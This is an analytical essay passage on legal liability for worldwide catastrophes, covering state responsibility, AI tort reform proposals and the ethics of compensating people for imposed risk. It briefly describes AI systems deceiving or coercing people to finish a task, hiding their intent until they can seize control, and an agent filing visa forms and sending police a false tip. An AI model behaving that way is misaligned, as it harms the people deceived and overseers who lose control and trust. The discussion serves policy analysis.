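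If C was the source, the worst-hit state would have to pay two states that were already better off. If A was the source, partial payment would still do some good. If A gave 20 to C, both would have 60. A would lose a quarter of its remaining output, and C's output would rise by half.

When every state is harmed, payments between them only move the loss around, as all compensation does. When a factory pays a farmer for a poisoned field, the crop is still gone. The payment is worthwhile because it shifts the loss to the party who ought to bear it or can bear it more easily. A state that owes compensation still owes it when it has been harmed too, just as a careless driver who breaks a leg still owes the pedestrian he injured, but how much the state can pay depends on what it has left.

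How large a global loss a state could pay for depends heavily on the size of its economy. On the borrowing terms used earlier, the United States could raise about $5.2 trillion, enough to cover a loss of nearly 6% of a year's output in every other country. A state with an output of $4 trillion could cover a loss of only about 0.6%. If the loss were larger, the state that caused it could pay only part of it, and other governments, which might have lent it money after a local disaster, would be borrowing for themselves.

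The source state's own injury gives it only a weak reason to take care, just as fear of death gives the head of a company only a weak reason to do so. State A bears 18% of the total damage. If 190 equal states suffered equally, the source state would bear about 0.5% of the total.

Sometimes every state is a source as well as a victim, and their claims may cancel out. If two states each do 10 of damage to the other, neither makes a net payment. Liability still deters harm when little or no money changes hands, as long as the states expect someone to enforce the claims. A state that reduces the damage it does from 10 to 4 would owe only 4 and could still claim 10, so it would receive a net 6.

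### Who may claim when everyone is a victim

Under article 42 of the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state is injured if another state breaches a duty owed to it individually. If the duty is owed to a group of states or to the whole world, a state usually counts as injured only if the breach "specially affects" it. The Commission explains in its commentary that the effect must set the state apart from the others. Read literally, this means that a breach that hurts all states equally specially affects none of them, so none could claim for itself.

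One way round this is to treat the no-harm rule as a duty owed to each state separately, as in the Trail Smelter case. Each state could then claim for the damage on its own territory, even if many others had suffered the same. Another way is to use Article 48, under which any state may demand that another stop breaching a duty owed to the international community as a whole (a duty *erga omnes*, "towards all"). A state that is not injured may also claim reparation, but only for the benefit of the injured state or the people the duty protects.

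*Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations* (Jackson and Paddeu, 2026) explains that the Commission wanted this rule because, without it, a state could escape reparation altogether whenever no individual state counted as injured. This can happen with damage to the climate. The Commission admitted in 2001 that the rule involved "a measure of progressive development", meaning it went further than states' existing practice.

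In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave an authoritative but non-binding advisory opinion on states' duties over climate change. It held that states owe all other states a duty to prevent significant transboundary harm to the climate system. It added that a state without an injury of its own may claim reparation only for those who are injured. Jackson and Paddeu observe that the court cited no practice to support this. They also report Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf's complaint that the court never decided whether small island states and others hit hard by rising seas count as injured under article 42 of the Articles on State Responsibility.

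In July 2026 Oyarzábal still listed as an open question whether a state may seek compensation on behalf of another. On 19 November 2026 the court ordered such compensation in a binding judgment, which found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The Gambia, a West African state that had suffered no injury, had brought the case. According to *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), a commentary on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, this was the court's first order of reparation at the request of an uninjured state.

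The precedent has limits. The Genocide Convention gave the court jurisdiction over Myanmar, but for most transboundary accidents a claimant would still need the source state's consent. The Rohingya are also an identifiable group of victims, and nobody has yet paid them. The IIMM, the United Nations body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar, explains in *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar* that the court left the amount of compensation to a later phase and gave Myanmar two years to report on it. Jackson and Paddeu raise two more practical problems: how to get the money to its intended recipients, and whether one state's claim would prevent others from suing later.

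### Several culprits and a long causal chain

Global harm often has many sources. When several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, article 47 lets a victim hold each of them responsible, but the victim may not collect more than it lost. This rule is harder to apply to climate change because each state commits its own breach, over decades, and the effects mix in the atmosphere.

The ICJ acknowledged the difficulty but held that the ordinary rules can deal with it. Scientists can work out each state's past and present contribution to total emissions. An injured state may claim against any state whose breach contributed to the damage, without pursuing all of them. The wrong is the failure to meet a duty, such as the duty to regulate polluters, not the emissions themselves. The court left it to later cases to divide responsibility among particular states.

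Payment can even be easier when several states are responsible. Suppose that in the three-state example, A caused 50% of the disaster, B 30% and C 20%, and each pays its share of the others' losses.

| State | Own loss | Share of the total loss of 110 | Net payment | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 55 | Pays 35 | 45 |
| B | 30 | 33 | Pays 3 | 67 |
| C | 60 | 22 | Receives 38 | 78 |

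All three can now pay what they owe, although none could have done so if it had been the only source of the harm. A's burden is still very heavy, and a court might have to consider whether the award was crippling. But the claims that looked uncollectable can now be collected, even though the harm still falls on every state.

The ICJ applied its usual test of causation to climate damage, which requires a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the harm. It rejected some states' argument that nobody could ever trace such damage to a particular state, and others' argument that courts should presume the link. Claimants must first show that climate change brought about the event or trend, such as a drought, which science can often establish. They must then show how much of the damage is due to the breach by a particular state or group of states. The court accepted that this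 link is weaker than in a case of local pollution, but said that proving it is not impossible.

A successful claimant's full reparation may include rebuilding infrastructure and restoring ecosystems. If the extent of the damage is uncertain, a court may, in exceptional cases, award an overall sum that is fair and within the range the evidence supports. The ICJ's opinion did not decide which states owe reparation or how much, so these questions, the hardest ones, are left to the first real claim. The Congolese claim against Uganda lost most of its value over evidence and causation, which suggests how much a claimant could lose at that stage.

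The rules behind these legal problems could be changed. States and judges wrote the rules on standing and shared responsibility, and have already extended them to fit global harm. Proof may remain difficult when the damage has many tangled causes, but a disaster with a single obvious source, such as one laboratory or one company, could harm every state and still be easy to trace.

### Harm is rarely equal

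The argument that universal harm is a separate reason for liability to fail is strongest if all states suffer alike, but they seldom do. The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest recent example of a shock that reached every country within months. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, but Britain's fell by about 10% and Spain's by about 11%, while the output of China, which Missouri sued over the pandemic, grew by a little over 2%. When losses differ this much, states that lost little or nothing could still compensate those that lost more.

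The activity that causes the harm may also have made the source state richer. Suppose state A was the only source and the activity had earned it an extra 40. A would have 120 after the disaster and could pay the 90 it owed. That would fully compensate B and C, bringing them back to 100, and leave A with 30. This works only if the state has kept the gains and the disaster has not wiped them out.

Victims' access to such gains depends partly on the law that applies before any harm occurs. *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* (2025) argues that if a state may lawfully let its industry damage other countries, that industry becomes more valuable and its victims bear the losses. From the 1960s, states accepted strict liability for nuclear energy, oil pollution and space objects, but the large emitters, both rich and developing, refused it for greenhouse gases.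 They regarded climate damage as a necessary result of useful, or at least very profitable, industrial growth. Their refusal left victims with losses that a stricter rule would have charged to those who profited.

Uneven harm helps liability only if the states that suffer least are also the ones that owe compensation. In climate models of a large nuclear war, Australia and New Zealand usually keep far more of their food production than countries in the northern hemisphere. They would have something to give, but if they took no part in the war they would owe no reparations, and anything they sent would be aid. The states that fought the war would owe the reparations, and they would probably be among those ruined by it.

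Liability can still work when harm falls on every state at once, but the source state loses the insurers and unharmed lenders who could help it after a local disaster, so its own resources run out sooner. A source state that loses 2% of its output along with everyone else may still be able to pay a good part of what it owes, but one that loses 60% may need help itself. A claim against it would then be worth little, even if every other state had the right to bring one.

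## Charging for near misses and sharing liability

In the worst cases so far, liability fails because the claim arises only after the disaster, when the payer is ruined or nobody is left to sue. A court could charge for the disaster earlier, when the same conduct causes a smaller accident and the payer is still solvent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has worked out such a scheme for AI. It challenges premise 4, that if nobody can pay after the harm, payment must come before it. Developers would pay before the large disaster but after a small accident, so a developer whose models had hurt nobody would pay nothing.

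### Three changes to the law

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes combining strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages so that developers expect to pay for all the harm they risk, including harm too large for anyone to collect damages for.

Weil wants strict liability because victims in a negligence case must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody knows how to make AI systems safe. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil compares the developer to a driver who hits a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a smaller car would have been enough. A court would be just as unlikely to ask whether a developer should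 have built a model at all.

American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and Weil thinks they could add advanced AI to the list, though they may not want to. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that judges seldom extend the list and usually do not hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects already sold.

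Developers would also need liability insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the amount of cover, and the developer could release the model if an insurer sold it that cover at a price it could afford. Weil hopes this would give a cautious insurer a say in the release decision at companies whose leaders dismiss the danger. But the insurance market is far from ready. He puts the largest existing policies of any kind at about $10 billion, and AI developers can buy only a small fraction of that. Requiring $10 billion of cover would keep many models off the market, and it would be hard to tell whether insurers had refused because the models were dangerous or because they had too little data.

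For disasters too large to insure, Weil would use punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's loss. Economists have long defended them where injurers often escape paying. If only one victim in four sues, an award of four times the loss makes the injurer pay for all the harm on average. Nobody can sue over human extinction, so Weil would add near-miss damages to smaller cases where somebody can sue, charging the developer for the expected loss from extinction.

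His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug and, unable to recruit enough people honestly, deceives or coerces them into joining. Perhaps a few hundred fall ill, and they would recover their own losses. The jury would then estimate how much uninsurable risk the developer took by deploying the system, and whether precautions against this accident would also have reduced that risk. A system that deceives people to finish a drug trial may do so again with more at stake, so the added damages could be large. They would be small or zero for a chatbot that libels a politician, because fixing that fault would probably do little to prevent a catastrophe.

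The scheme needs a line between insurable and uninsurable losses. Weil sets it at $1 trillion in his paper, but he told Filan that he would start lower and raise it for any developer that proved it could buy more insurance. If a developer had a $100 billion policy, ordinary damages would apply to losses up to that amount, and near-miss damages would address the risk of larger ones.

### The price of a warning accident

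Suppose that deploying a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the developer should pay $1 billion on average. Let p be the chance of the disaster, L its size, and q the chance that the same deployment first causes an accident over which someone can sue. The extra charge for that accident should then be:

p · L / q

The charge must be larger when the warning accident is less likely. The table shows the charge for several values of q and what a developer with $50 billion would pay on average. It leaves out the ordinary damages for the accident itself.

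| Chance of a warning accident | Extra charge | Average payment by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $500 million |
| 0.1% | $1,000 billion | $50 million |

At 1%, the charge is twice what the developer has, so the capacity problem returns, though in a much milder form. If the developer faced only a lawsuit over the disaster itself, and someone survived to bring it, the average payment would be $5 million (a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50 billion). Near-miss damages would give the developer a hundred times that incentive, even though it could pay only half of them.

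### Missing and hidden warnings

A very capable AI system might behave well until it could take control and then leave nobody to sue. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that near-miss damages would not deter disasters that are unlikely to give any warning, and that other policies would have to address them. He does not claim to know how common such disasters are, but he told Filan that a system might attempt a takeover too early and fail, or might pursue a narrow goal, such as completing the drug trial, without caring whether it was caught afterwards. Near-miss damages could work if developers expected even a few such accidents. In principle the accidents need never happen, because a developer that expects to pay for them will try to prevent them.

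Events in 2026 give some support to the idea that warnings will come. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, reports that OpenAI disclosed breaches of several other services besides the break-in at Hugging Face. In October Anthropic revealed that an internal AI agent had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, reports that little came of either, because the applications were incomplete and the tip ended up as spam.

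Fortunately, the incidents caused hardly anyone a loss, but that also left few people with grounds to sue. Anthropic told the governments involved only months after the incidents, apparently because it had just found them in old logs. Near-miss damages require a victim who has suffered some harm and knows who caused it. If only half of all warning accidents lead to a claim, the charge in each case has to double.

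Developers might also suppress the warnings without reducing the danger. Suppose the developer in the example could spend $100 million on a filter that cuts the chance of a warning accident from 50% to 25% without making the disaster any less likely. If the court still charged $2 billion for an accident, the filter would save the developer $500 million in charges on average, so the developer would buy it. A court that knew about the filter would raise the charge to $4 billion to remove the saving, but it would first have to work out how likely the accident had been.

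Weil shares this worry, and his partial remedy is to impose the heaviest damages for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger danger, so that the cheapest way to avoid the charge is to make the system safer. This works only to the extent that juries can identify those accidents.

### Constitutional limits and guesswork

Punitive damages in America normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has limited their size on due process grounds. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it held that few awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would be valid. If the drug trial did $20 million of harm, nine times that would be $180 million, or 9% of the $2 billion charge. In 2007 the court also barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for injuries to people outside the case, who would include nearly all the victims of a hypothetical catastrophe.

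An older decision, *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), is more helpful. The court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm had it succeeded. But the defendant had acted in bad faith, and Weil wants developers to pay near-miss damages even when they were neither malicious nor reckless.

Trout objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and would force a change across all of tort law. Weil largely agrees about the difficulty and does not expect courts to make the change. But state legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, and a statute would warn developers in advance, which might satisfy due process's requirement of fair notice. He concedes that American legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. He hopes that a duty to pay for harm will look moderate to politicians who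 are also considering a ban.

Trout also expects courts to guess, producing estimates that vary widely and ignore much of what experts know. Weil replies that juries already put figures on pain and suffering after hearing rival experts. They would have to estimate only the risk that the developer should have seen when it deployed the system, not the chance that AI destroys humanity. Their errors would do little harm if they were as often too high as too low, since developers respond to the award they expect on average.

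That is true only if the developer can pay the awards in full. Suppose the right charge is $40 billion, but half of juries award nothing and the other half award $80 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $50 billion would pay only $25 billion on average.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula that raises damages steeply for each listed sign of danger. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and notes that many of the signs, such as whether a system improves itself, are matters of degree. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The resulting estimates would be uncertain too, but juries could at least start from the same figures.

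Trout suspects that developers facing such unpredictable awards would rather invest in good lawyers than in safety. He would prefer to charge them a fee in advance. Weil argues that setting a fee takes more knowledge than awarding damages after an accident, because someone would have to judge how dangerous each system was before it had done anything, while a court would have some evidence from the accident. Weil seems right about this, but the advantage depends on an accident happening and reaching a court. Van der Merwe and his co-authors note that most viable claims end in settlements, and that a judgment can take years or decades.

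### Making competitors pay for each other

Under Weil's scheme, a developer still pays alone. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes making its competitors pay as well. A company that causes a catastrophe would pay until its money runs out, and the other leading developers would then cover the rest. They would owe nothing before the disaster. Each one's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman takes the idea from American guaranty funds, which make solvent insurers cover a failed insurer's customers. The second layer of the Price-Anderson Act is similar but caps each reactor owner's payment.

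Suppose five AI companies are worth $500 billion each, and one causes a loss of $1 trillion. It pays $500 billion, and the other four pay $125 billion each. This works if the others keep their value, but a disaster caused by one AI company would probably turn customers and regulators against all of them. After Fukushima, Japan shut down every reactor within 14 months, including those of utilities that had had no accident. If each of the five companies lost nine-tenths of its value, as Fukushima's operator, TEPCO, did, together they could pay only $250 billion. Some losses would be too large even for a healthy industry. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

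Friedman also wants to make the race for market share less dangerous. If a developer had to pay for a rival's disaster, it would have a reason to watch the rival, agree on safety practices with it, and share tools that make everyone's systems safer. He would exempt such agreements from antitrust law to remove any doubt that they are legal.

Companies may take more risks if others share the cost. Friedman's main solution is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before the others pay anything. He would consider an exception for a company close to an important safety discovery, whose failure might put its staff and technology in worse hands. The others might then pay sooner, as a loan.

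The plan gives competitors more reason to watch each other than power to act on what they see. A developer could refuse to show competitors its models, perhaps with good reason, since they could use safety complaints to hold it back. The formula also tracks a company's size better than its care, at least with the measures Friedman suggests, so a large company with excellent safeguards could owe more than a small, reckless one.

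A mutual insurer could have more control over the companies. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes one for leading AI developers. A mutual belongs to its customers, who pay premiums before any accident and share its losses. Many mutuals, including those that insure most of the world's merchant ships, can also demand extra payments from members after a bad year. The AI mutual would enforce safety standards, have its members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. The proposal is partly a response to the weakness of lawsuits, most of which lawyers settle without any expert inquiry into what went wrong.

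Common standards would protect a careful member from being undercut by a careless one, as long as neither could switch to another insurer. In 1781 the Philadelphia Contributionship, America's oldest mutual, stopped insuring houses with trees in front of them because it considered the trees a fire hazard. Three years later, owners who wanted to keep their trees founded a rival insurer. An AI mutual would face the same problem unless governments made insurance compulsory and prevented developers from buying cover with laxer standards. It would also have only a handful of members, who might all get into financial trouble at the same time.

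### The American debate in 2026

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for legislatures to adopt. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out when a developer would be strictly liable:

- Its model has killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, done $1 billion or more of property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months.
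- The model is a general-purpose system capable of such harm, and training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

If several developers had contributed to the model, victims could collect the full sum from any of them. A developer that released a model's weights, allowing anyone to run and modify it, would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to their customers.

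The bill differs from Weil's scheme most in how it treats small accidents. If an AI system killed 50 people and did no other damage, any claims would still fall under existing law. Weil would use such accidents to charge developers for the risk of larger ones. Above the bill's thresholds, the developer would be liable for all the harm but might be unable to pay. The institute warns of harm too great for any insurer to absorb, but its summary of the bill lists no duty to insure and no near-miss damages.

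The Trump administration also favours liability, but mainly under existing law. *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026) reports that on 15 September Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold AI's creators liable for what they build. He rejected any government shield for the companies, saying "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Refusing a shield avoids the loss of deterrence that comes with the liability caps in nuclear law, but it leaves victims with only the developer's own money and insurance to rely on.

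David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, agrees with Bessent that existing liability law would work better than new rules. The legal experts cited in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) are less sure. They say that existing law may be too weak and that few precedents settle how careful a developer must be. A model's behaviour also depends on the developer and the user, so each can blame the other. On 9 October the administration's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences. Prompt disclosure would help any liability scheme, because people cannot sue over an accident they don't know about.

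Kahn worries that strict liability might not work, might restrict open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. The last is plausible if a developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes would rather do the work itself. The open-source worry is also real, because a developer cannot recall a model that others have copied. But for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, discouraging release is much of the purpose of strict liability.

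A House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, and on the same day the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a plan for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### What foreign victims would gain

All of these reforms are domestic, but their deterrent effect would cross borders. If an American company makes its model safer for fear of American juries, the model is safer in Kenya too. How much safer depends on whose losses the juries count. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if a legislature allowed near-miss damages only for harm at home, a developer that should pay $1 billion for a risk of extinction would pay about $40 million. Strict rules might also drive developers to countries with weaker ones, as Weil acknowledges. He adds that liability would do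 little about a state's own AI project, because governments can claim immunity and respond more to politics than to damages.

Compensation is harder to get across a border. A Kenyan victim could sue at home, but a Kenyan judgment would be hard to collect from a developer with few assets in Kenya. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. The victim could also sue in the United States, where the developer has its money, but American judges may send such cases abroad. In 1986 a New York judge sent the claims against Union Carbide over the Bhopal gas leak to India. The Indian government, which had asked for about $3 billion, settled them in 1989 for $470 million.

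Near-miss damages would be the hardest part to collect abroad. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments lets courts refuse to enforce damages that exceed the actual loss, and the highest courts of Germany and Japan had already refused to enforce American punitive awards. Claims between states face a similar limit, because the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility provide compensation for damage and do not allow one state to punish another. Canada therefore could not have charged the Soviet Union for the worse accident that Cosmos 954 might have caused.

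Shared residual liability and a mutual could both pay foreigners after a disaster, if their rules admitted foreign claims and the money lasted. Near-miss damages would go to the victims of the smaller accident, and Weil would let legislatures divert part of them to a fund for AI safety. He intends the damages to deter developers, not to compensate everyone at risk. A legislature could instead divide the $2 billion charge among the world's eight billion people, but each would get 25 cents, and only if the warning accident happened. People exposed to the same danger by a developer that had no such accident would receive nothing.

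## Whether exposure to a risk is itself owed compensation

Not compensating people for a danger that never causes an accident is a failing only if they are owed compensation for the exposure itself (premise 3).

Adar and Perry (2023) explain in *Negligence Without Harm* that negligence law generally awards no compensation for exposure to a risk alone, though they think it should. Sheila Scheuerman, in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, describes American courts as "intractably divided" over suits by people who bought a defective product that has not yet hurt them. She opposes compensation for exposure alone because, in her view, a risk by itself does not set back anyone's interests, and neither justice nor general welfare justifies making people pay for it.

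### The Risk Compensation Principle

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) is the best-known statement of the opposite view. Under its Risk Compensation Principle, policymakers who aim at the public good should consider arranging compensation for people whom someone else's activity puts at risk. The payment is for the "probabilistic harm they incur", so it does not depend on whether the harm occurs. The paper gives special weight to cases where full compensation afterwards would be impossible because the victim would be dead or the injurer would lack money and insurance.

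The argument also covers cases where payment would not come "for other reasons". This extension is less convincing, because a debtor like China, which rejects the award to Missouri, would be no more willing to pay in advance.

One example given is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If someone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, she shares the risk without taking part or agreeing to it. The argument is that fairness therefore requires giving her a share of the benefits if things turn out well.

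Bostrom and colleagues make a weaker claim than premise 3. They ask policymakers to consider compensation but do not say that the developer owes it. They also avoid defending any particular moral theory. They address their argument to people who already care about fairness, and it gives others no reason to consider compensation.

A company that must pay for the harm it risks, but earns nothing from the benefits it brings to others, may give up projects that are worth doing. Suppose a laboratory expects a profit of $10 million from an experiment that also imposes $30 million of expected harm on other people and brings them $50 million of expected benefits that the laboratory cannot charge for. Counting everyone, the experiment has an expected net benefit of $30 million. The laboratory would go ahead if it owed nothing, but if it had to pay for the expected harm, it would expect to lose $20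 million and would cancel.

How much this matters depends on the size of the uncharged benefits. If they were only $5 million, the experiment would do more harm than good and the charge would rightly stop it. For successful innovations, the benefits can be very large. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value they created. But the caution concerns incentives, and a government could address it by subsidising the benefits. It does not weaken the girl's claim, since a gain to someone in France does not compensate her for a risk to her life.

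### A right against imposed risk

The philosopher David McCarthy offers a firmer basis for premise 3 in *Liability and risk* (1996). He criticises the standard view that one person is liable to another only after causing them harm, and centres liability on the imposed risk instead.

In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), McCarthy argues that everyone has a right that other people not impose risks of harm on them. He holds that it can be permissible to infringe this right, so it does not forbid ordinary activities such as driving or cooking on gas. Similarly, someone who will die without a little of an absent neighbour's medicine may take it, but then owes the neighbour compensation. A small benefit can justify a tiny risk, but larger risks need larger benefits, and some risks are so severe that no benefit justifies them except in self-defence and similar cases. The person who infringes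 the right generally owes compensation, whether or not the act was permissible.

He measures a risk by its expected harm. A one in ten chance of losing $100 is worth $10 to someone who cares only about averages, and there are two ways to make up for it:

- Under the Direct Payment Rule, the person who imposes the risk pays $10 straight away.
- Under the Natural Lottery Rule, that person pays $100 if the loss happens and nothing if it does not.

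Someone who is certain to receive the $100 is no worse off whether or not the harm occurs, so the guarantee is full compensation for the risk. Ordinary liability therefore already compensates people for exposure, provided that the liable party can pay.

For most risks, McCarthy prefers the Natural Lottery Rule, which guarantees compensation to those who are harmed, over direct payment to everyone exposed. For a one in 10,000 risk, direct payment would require 10,000 times as many payments in the long run. Someone would also have to identify everyone at risk and estimate the probability of harm, which is notoriously difficult, whereas a guarantee doesn't require anyone to know the probability.

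That looks like a case against paying in advance, but it depends on the guarantee being sound. Let p be the probability of a loss, H its size and f the fraction that the victim could actually collect. The guarantee then leaves this much of the risk uncompensated:

p · (1 − f) · H

A one in a thousand risk of losing $100,000 calls for $100 in compensation. If the injurer could pay only a fifth of the loss, the guarantee of payment after the harm is worth $20, and the injurer still owes $80 now. In an extinction, f, the fraction of the loss the injurer could pay, is zero, so the whole amount is due beforehand. This is premise 4, which follows from McCarthy's own rules. It also explains why an insured driver owes nothing to the pedestrians he misses, while someone who endangers the whole world might owe something to everybody.

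The case for compensating people for a risk itself is stronger when the risk is of death. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, discuss McCarthy's example of Jones, a hospital visitor whom scientists accidentally expose to radiation. The exposure slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. If she has to wait until she develops the cancer to be compensated, probably no sum will make up for her early death. But she might have agreed to the small extra risk beforehand for some payment, so compensating her for the risk is easier than compensating her for the cancer.

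Robert Nozick considers similar options in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A society could forbid a risky act, allow it if the person who does it pays anyone who gets hurt, or allow it if that person pays everyone at risk. Nozick points out that people paid for bearing a risk could pool the money and fully compensate those who are hurt. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest building the pool into the rule. In their example, each of ten drivers has a 5% chance of causing a $200 injury to each of the others. Each driver is liable for $90, or $10 for each of the other nine, and only injured drivers receive money. The total of $900 equals the expected cost of the injuries. A pool could not compensate anyone for extinction, because all its members would be dead.

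McCarthy's argument is weakest where it moves from whether an act is permissible to whether it requires compensation. He reasons that a 10% chance of a harm of 10 is as hard to justify as a certain harm of 1. Since the certain harm creates a duty to compensate, the risk should create a parallel one. He calls this "only a gesture toward an argument" until he has spelled out the rules above. A critic can accept that the two acts are equally hard to justify but deny that both require compensation, because a person exposed to a risk that never results in harm may have no loss to compensate.

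### Dangers that pass unnoticed

*‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (Bowen 2022) describes a woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. The gun does not fire. Suppose the housemate never finds out. Almost everyone would say that the woman did something wrong, but philosophers disagree about whether she also harmed her housemate.

Claire Finkelstein, in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), argues that exposure to a risk is itself a harm. As Bowen explains it, people want not to be at risk, and exposing them to risk frustrates that desire, which makes them worse off even if they never know about the risk. Bowen replies that people want to avoid risks mainly because they want to avoid injuries. A man who hopes for snow so that he can ski, and then never goes skiing, gains nothing from the snow. Likewise, frustrating someone's wish for safety does no harm if no injury follows. Zhou, in *Undesirably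 risky affairs*, defends the desire account but acknowledges that it is widely unpopular.

Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, relies on autonomy instead. Someone who sets a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even from people who never walk there. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, doubts that a risk reduces people's options if they are unaware of it. Oberdiek concedes that a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from someone who lives and works in a city. Bowen adds that babies have no autonomy to reduce, yet playing Russian roulette on a baby is a serious matter. The account also seems to fit extinction risk badly, because that risk is the same wherever a person goes and so makes every option slightly worse without removing any.

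Handfield and Pisciotta set out the legal philosopher Stephen Perry's argument that risk is not a harm. If physical laws fix every event in advance, a gun that did not fire was never going to fire, and anyone who knew all the facts would have put the risk at zero. The size of a risk therefore depends on how much people know, and whether someone has suffered harm should not depend on that.

Thomas Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2022), argues that a risk cannot by itself interfere with anybody's interests. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, discusses Rowe's example of a lottery machine that fires a gun at a man on a bench if ball 13 comes out. A guardian of the man's interests who knew that another ball would come out would pay nothing to remove the risk. Stefánsson answers that if such knowledge is possible, there is no true risk to remove. He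 defines the true risk as the best judgement anyone could make from the facts. If even that judgement leaves some chance of a shot, the guardian may have good reason to pay.

Perry and Rowe seem right that risk alone is not a harm, since it is hard to say how the sleeping housemate's life went worse. But premise 3 does not depend on risk being a harm. Handfield and Pisciotta require only that imposing it be a wrong, and Rowe accepts that it can be. Whether an act is wrong depends on the evidence available at the time. The woman with the gun is no less guilty if a physicist later proves that it could not have fired. For the same reason, what a developer owes would depend on the risk a careful person would have estimated, and a founder's sincere optimism would not reduce it.

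A wrong that leaves no loss still might not call for compensation. The law can punish an attempted murder without paying the intended victim, and a fine or an order to stop may be a better response to a danger that has passed. This objection is strong for most risks, because the victims can sue if the harm occurs. For extinction, it would mean that the people who created the risk never owed anything to anyone, because there is no harm before the disaster and nobody left to claim afterwards. A fine would also make them owe something, but the reason to pay the people at risk instead of a treasury is that the right belongs to them.

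Nozick suggests that a risk may itself violate someone's rights because it makes them afraid, but that reason does not apply to the girl in Azerbaijan, who does not know about the risk. McCarthy's right covers her whether she knows or not. She would never file a claim, though, so some public body would have to pay her without being asked.

### Dangers that also bring benefits

George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) ties liability to risks that are not mutual. Two drivers on the same road endanger each other about equally, so on his principle neither should have to pay merely for adding to that ordinary danger. A pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who pose no comparable danger to the pilot, and should pay if the aircraft falls on them. Fletcher requires an injury, so he does not support payment for exposure alone, but his test helps decide which exposures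 deserve attention. Two countries with similar AI projects put each other at similar risk, but the risk they impose on Azerbaijan is not mutual if it has no such project.

Adam Slavny, in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects Fletcher's principle. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits. People who live under a flight path may also fly, and some chose their house because it was cheap. Neither point helps a developer much against the girl in the village, because she cannot move away from a worldwide risk and nobody has promised her any of the gains.

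Suppose she does gain. On McCarthy's definition, people are compensated for a risk when a benefit leaves their prospects as good as they would have been without the risk or the benefit. If an AI project exposes her to a risk worth $100 a year and brings her medicine worth $300 a year, she is better off, and the developer might owe her nothing more.

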